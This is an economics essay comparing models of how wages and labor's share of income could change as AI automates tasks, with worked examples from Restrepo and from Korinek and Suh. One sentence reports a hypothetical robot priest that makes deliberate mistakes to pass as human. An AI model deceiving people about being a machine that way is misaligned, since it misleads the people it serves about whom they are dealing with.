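In a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a counterexample. Spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement, so a faster machine is no substitute for a sprinter. Patients mostly want to get better, so they might accept a machine that made them better. Restrepo's argument is therefore persuasive for much of medicine and therapy but weak for sport.

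It is hard to tell how much work resembles sport. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, and these services now employ many people. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether customers value the service itself or having a person provide it. A parent who pays for a tutor may want a human tutor, or may just want the child to pass. Thompson and colleagues also suggest that people might work for the sake of working, but that could keep them occupied without paying them much.

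Korinek and Suh examine how much work would have to be reserved for humans to support wages. They use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps human after machines can do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labor. Labor remains scarce as long as the reserved share of tasks is larger than labor's share of the combined supply of capital and labor.

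For example, suppose machines can do nine times as much work as the whole workforce. People then supply a tenth of the total capacity, so society must reserve more than a tenth of tasks for them. If it reserves only a twentieth, there are too many people for the reserved jobs, and some must compete with machines elsewhere. Priests, judges and lawmakers are a tiny part of today's workforce, so reserving only their jobs would fall far short of the share needed.

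The required share of reserved work shrinks as machines multiply, so reserved work can decline without stopping wage growth if it declines slowly enough. Suppose capital would grow by 4 percent a year in a fully automated economy and σ is 0.5. Wages then grow fastest in the long run if the reserved share falls by 2 percent a year, and they stop growing if it falls by 4 percent a year. This result depends on σ being below 1, meaning that more machine-made goods are a poor substitute for the human services.

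Some nostalgic jobs may not last. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become untenable to leave many cases to people. Robots might also become hard to tell from human workers. A robot priest, for example, could make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

### Steering AI toward new human tasks

In their 2026 paper with Simon Johnson on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and Autor want companies to build more AI tools that make human expertise more valuable and create new work for people. They do not expect the market to produce enough of these tools by itself, partly because of the bias toward too much automation described in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

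There is some evidence that public policy can create new work. Autor and colleagues' study of government-financed factories in the Second World War suggests that people develop new expertise where demand for it appears. Governments also pay for much of health care and education, so they could buy AI tools that help nurses and teachers do more difficult work. However, the wartime factories created demand for things that the machines of the time could not make without people.

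Steering can achieve less if AI becomes fully general, because a company that can build an AI tool to help a nurse with a new task could also build one that does the task alone. Steering would still affect which tasks appear and how soon AI takes them over, and a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who had just trained for the work. But to keep a task human permanently, society would have to choose not to automate it.

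Korinek and Suh estimate how much output such restraint would lose. They simulate an economy in which AI could do everything within 20 years, but a planner slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The planner starts holding automation back in period 14. After that, wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but it eventually reaches almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

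## What would people earn if AI could do all the new work?

People could still have jobs if AI could do every task, including new ones, but it is less clear what those jobs would pay. Two models seem to give opposite answers. Korinek and Suh find that wages could collapse, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy with no automation.

### Why wages can fall before automation is complete

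Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task up to a complexity limit, which rises as computing improves. Only people can do the tasks above that limit. New jobs add nothing to the ranking because they only recombine basic functions already in it.

Here is an example worked from their equations, with numbers chosen for simplicity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, so tasks mostly need each other. Productivity is 1, and the economy has three units of capital and one of labor. In tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor. If machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, then as long as labor is scarce,

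output = 1 / [Φ² / 3 + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = output² × (1 − Φ)²

Labor stops being scarce when machines can do 75 percent of tasks. From then on, output is simply capital plus labor, or 4.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

When half the tasks are automated, three units of capital do that half and one unit of labor does the rest. The human tasks hold back production, so extra labor is very valuable. When 75 percent are automated, the same capital is spread over more tasks and all the labor goes to the remaining quarter. Each task then gets the same amount of work, so a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

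The wage in this example peaks when machines can do 50 percent of tasks and is back to its starting level when they can do 75 percent. The fall can be sharper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterward drop by about 85 percent. Rising wages during partial automation are therefore weak evidence that further automation will also raise them.

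### The race between automation and capital

More capital can keep the wage from falling for a while. In the worked example, if capital grows from three units to nine while machines can do 75 percent of tasks, the wage is 4 instead of 1. But if machines can do everything, the wage is 1 however much capital there is, because labor is no longer scarce in any task.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race, all starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income.

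| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Grow about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

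The 20- and 5-year timelines are assumptions based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The contrast between output and wages is more informative. After wages collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, they stay flat while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. As with jobs that society reserves for people, the human share of tasks must shrink slowly enough for capital to keep up. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it must shrink by less than 18 percent a year.

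Labor's share of income can shrink toward zero even if wages rise forever. If machines take over 15 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by 18 percent a year in the long run and wages by 6 percent. Korinek and Suh's growth rates imply that the labor share approaches zero at automation rates in this range, although they write that it approaches one.

They also take the speed of automation as given. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, reports the objection that high wages give firms a reason to automate, as they do in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model. A long tail of difficult human tasks might therefore not last as long as the business-as-usual scenario suggests.

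How far wages would fall is much less certain. The economist Philip Trammell argues that economic theory gives no particular reason to expect a low final wage. People would still use equipment alongside robots. Wages would fall if robots that can replace a person were cheap, but they could end up higher than before full automation if building such a robot took a lot of capital compared with the equipment a worker uses. Korinek and Suh also show that automated research could raise productivity enough to restart wage growth after a collapse.

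### A ceiling set by the cost of compute

Restrepo models an economy in which either people or computing power (compute) can do any kind of work. He assumes that each kind takes a finite amount of compute and that the total supply of compute keeps growing.

Some work is essential to growth, such as producing energy and delivering goods. Suppose AI grows all the food and people deliver it. Food production can expand with compute, but deliveries cannot, so the price of delivery rises until it is worth using compute to deliver food too. By this reasoning, AI eventually does all essential work, although people may do some of it as well.

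Once that happens, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute that would replace them:

wage ≤ value of a unit of compute × units needed to do the worker's job

Suppose AI needs 1,000 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could instead produce 4 cents' worth of something else. The accountant can earn at most $40 an hour, because above that the firm would save money by using AI. Pay does not fall to zero, because the accountant's work frees compute for other uses.

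Some work stays human because the economy can grow without it, and the wage ceiling applies to that work too. People keep these jobs by doing them for less than the compute would cost, so the jobs can offer steady employment, but their wages can't keep rising with output.

Labor's share of income then approaches zero as compute grows, but pay doesn't fall. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace the whole workforce. Labor gets half of all income if the economy has 100 units, 10 percent if it has 900, and 1 percent if it has 9,900, but total pay is the same in all three cases.

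Pay can still grow if technology makes each unit of compute more productive. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets AI also do science. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and the parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find has a moderate value of 2, technology improves by 5 percent a year and output grows by 15 percent. His equations imply that wages rise with technology, so workers get richer even as their share of income shrinks.

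Restrepo's list of possible kinds of work is fixed, so it does not include new tasks, but the ceiling on pay is easy to extend to them. Suppose someone invents a new kind of work ten years from now, and AI can do an hour of it with 1,000 units of compute. If a unit is still worth 4 cents, the most a person can earn from that work is again $40 an hour, regardless of when it was invented.

New work would raise the wage ceiling if AI needed more compute to replace the people doing it, or if the work made compute more valuable. A task that takes AI 2,500 units of compute allows a wage of up to $100. But for wages to keep pace with output through harder tasks alone, the compute needed to replace a worker would have to grow as fast as the economy. People could also earn more than the ceiling until AI learned the new task, and the value of this temporary premium would depend on how long the learning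 took.

### What comparative advantage secures

Economists often answer fears about AI with comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives an example in which a certain amount of compute would produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

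Under Restrepo's ceiling, the doctor can earn no more than the value of the compute needed to replace her. Replacing her $200 of care takes a fifth of the compute, which is worth $400 in engineering, so she keeps the job. Now suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the same compute is worth only $500 in its best other use. A fifth of it then costs a clinic $100, so the clinic will pay her no more than that for the same care. She can still find work, but at half her previous pay.

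Noahpinion replies that a richer society will want ever more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses will keep rising. This is the main disagreement with Restrepo, in whose basic model the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level, because doubling the compute eventually only doubles what it produces. Demand alone does not raise that value. Better technology can, but wages then grow more slowly than output.

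Comparative advantage therefore secures a positive wage, but not a high one or one that grows with output. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that this wage could be too low to buy food. The 2026 version of the Noahpinion post also explains that good wages depend on limits specific to AI, such as scarce compute or restrictions on data centers. If AI and people compete for the same land and energy, people could end up like horses, which were still useful for pulling things but not worth the cost of their stables and care.

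### Different starting points

The worked example also explains why the two papers seem to disagree, even though both results can be true in the same economy. The wage is 1 with no automation, 2.25 at its peak and 1 again with full automation. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation and finds that total wages are no lower. Korinek and Suh's collapse is the fall from 2.25 to 1.

In his proof, Restrepo imagines moving a representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before AI. If the move increased total output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy. So the workers must be producing at least that much where they are, and they are paid accordingly.

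However, the result compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could lose in the move to full automation. They are right, and this makes the result much less reassuring for anyone working now. The result also covers only total wages, so workers with particular skills can earn less even if the total rises.

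### Land, demand and political power

The zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy it needs. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earths as another resource that could limit growth. Korinek and Suh simulate the effect by giving a fixed resource 10 percent of income in their business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks that machines cannot do.

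Barnett expects shortages of this kind to outweigh technological progress eventually. Rapid progress can offset them for a time, but he argues that physics limits how far technology can improve. He guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years of 2025, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years. The timing is the weakest part of these estimates. Trammell notes that natural resources receive a small share of income today, so their scarcity should have little effect at first. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

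Demand could also change. Restrepo assumes that doubling all labor and compute doubles what people value. Thompson and colleagues doubt this because people can have enough of some goods and want others mainly for status. The wage ceiling would fall if extra compute produced things that people valued less and less, but wages for work that had to be human could rise if people spent more on it. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the paper, Restrepo replies that even an infinitely valued art form would support rising wages for only a select few. That seems right for star performers but would be less convincing for teaching or care if most customers insisted on human workers.

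Thompson and colleagues also argued in 2025 that compute might stay too expensive for AI to replace people widely. They cited, in part, AI scoring far below people on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out and applying unfamiliar rules, despite enormous increases in spending per task. That evidence is out of date, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI has passed the human baseline. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per task, while human participants received $5 per task plus a fee for showing up.

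ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100 percent in July 2026 on the public demo of a successor test made up of games, at a cost of $2,986. Developers can study the demo games in advance, so this score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems. Neither test measures the cost of doing a whole job. Costs can fall even if chips improve slowly. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

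Their remaining objection is to Restrepo's assumption that competition pays workers the full value of what they add. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might change the rules that determine who gets what. Trammell expects most people to eventually live on investments or redistribution, which would make those rules more important than wages.

### Gradual or abrupt

Restrepo describes two ways of reaching the ceiling. In the gradual one, firms know how to automate a task but lack the compute to do it cheaply. Suppose replacing a worker initially takes $100 of compute an hour. As compute becomes more plentiful, that cost falls toward $40, and the worker's pay falls with it. People gradually leave automated tasks, and total wages rise throughout, although some workers' pay falls for a time.

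In the abrupt transition, compute is plentiful but AI cannot yet do some essential work. A worker might earn $100 an hour because only people can do that work, even though the compute to replace them would cost only $40 an hour. Once AI can do the last task that required the worker's skill, their pay drops straight to $40. Total wages can jump up or down during the transition.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares the abrupt path with the high pay of electricians and other trades. Construction workers on US data centers earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects. This fits the idea that work AI cannot do earns a temporary premium. But since the comparison is between construction projects, the pay gap may mostly reflect the rush to build data centers.

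Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths, because automating some tasks requires better AI and automating others requires cheaper compute. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show how unevenly AI could affect workers before it is fully general. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

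The scenario assumes no rapid progress in physical automation, and its higher wages outside cognitive work depend on that assumption. It probably also understates what displaced workers lose, because it assumes that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns the same as everyone else in the new group, with no penalty for lost experience.
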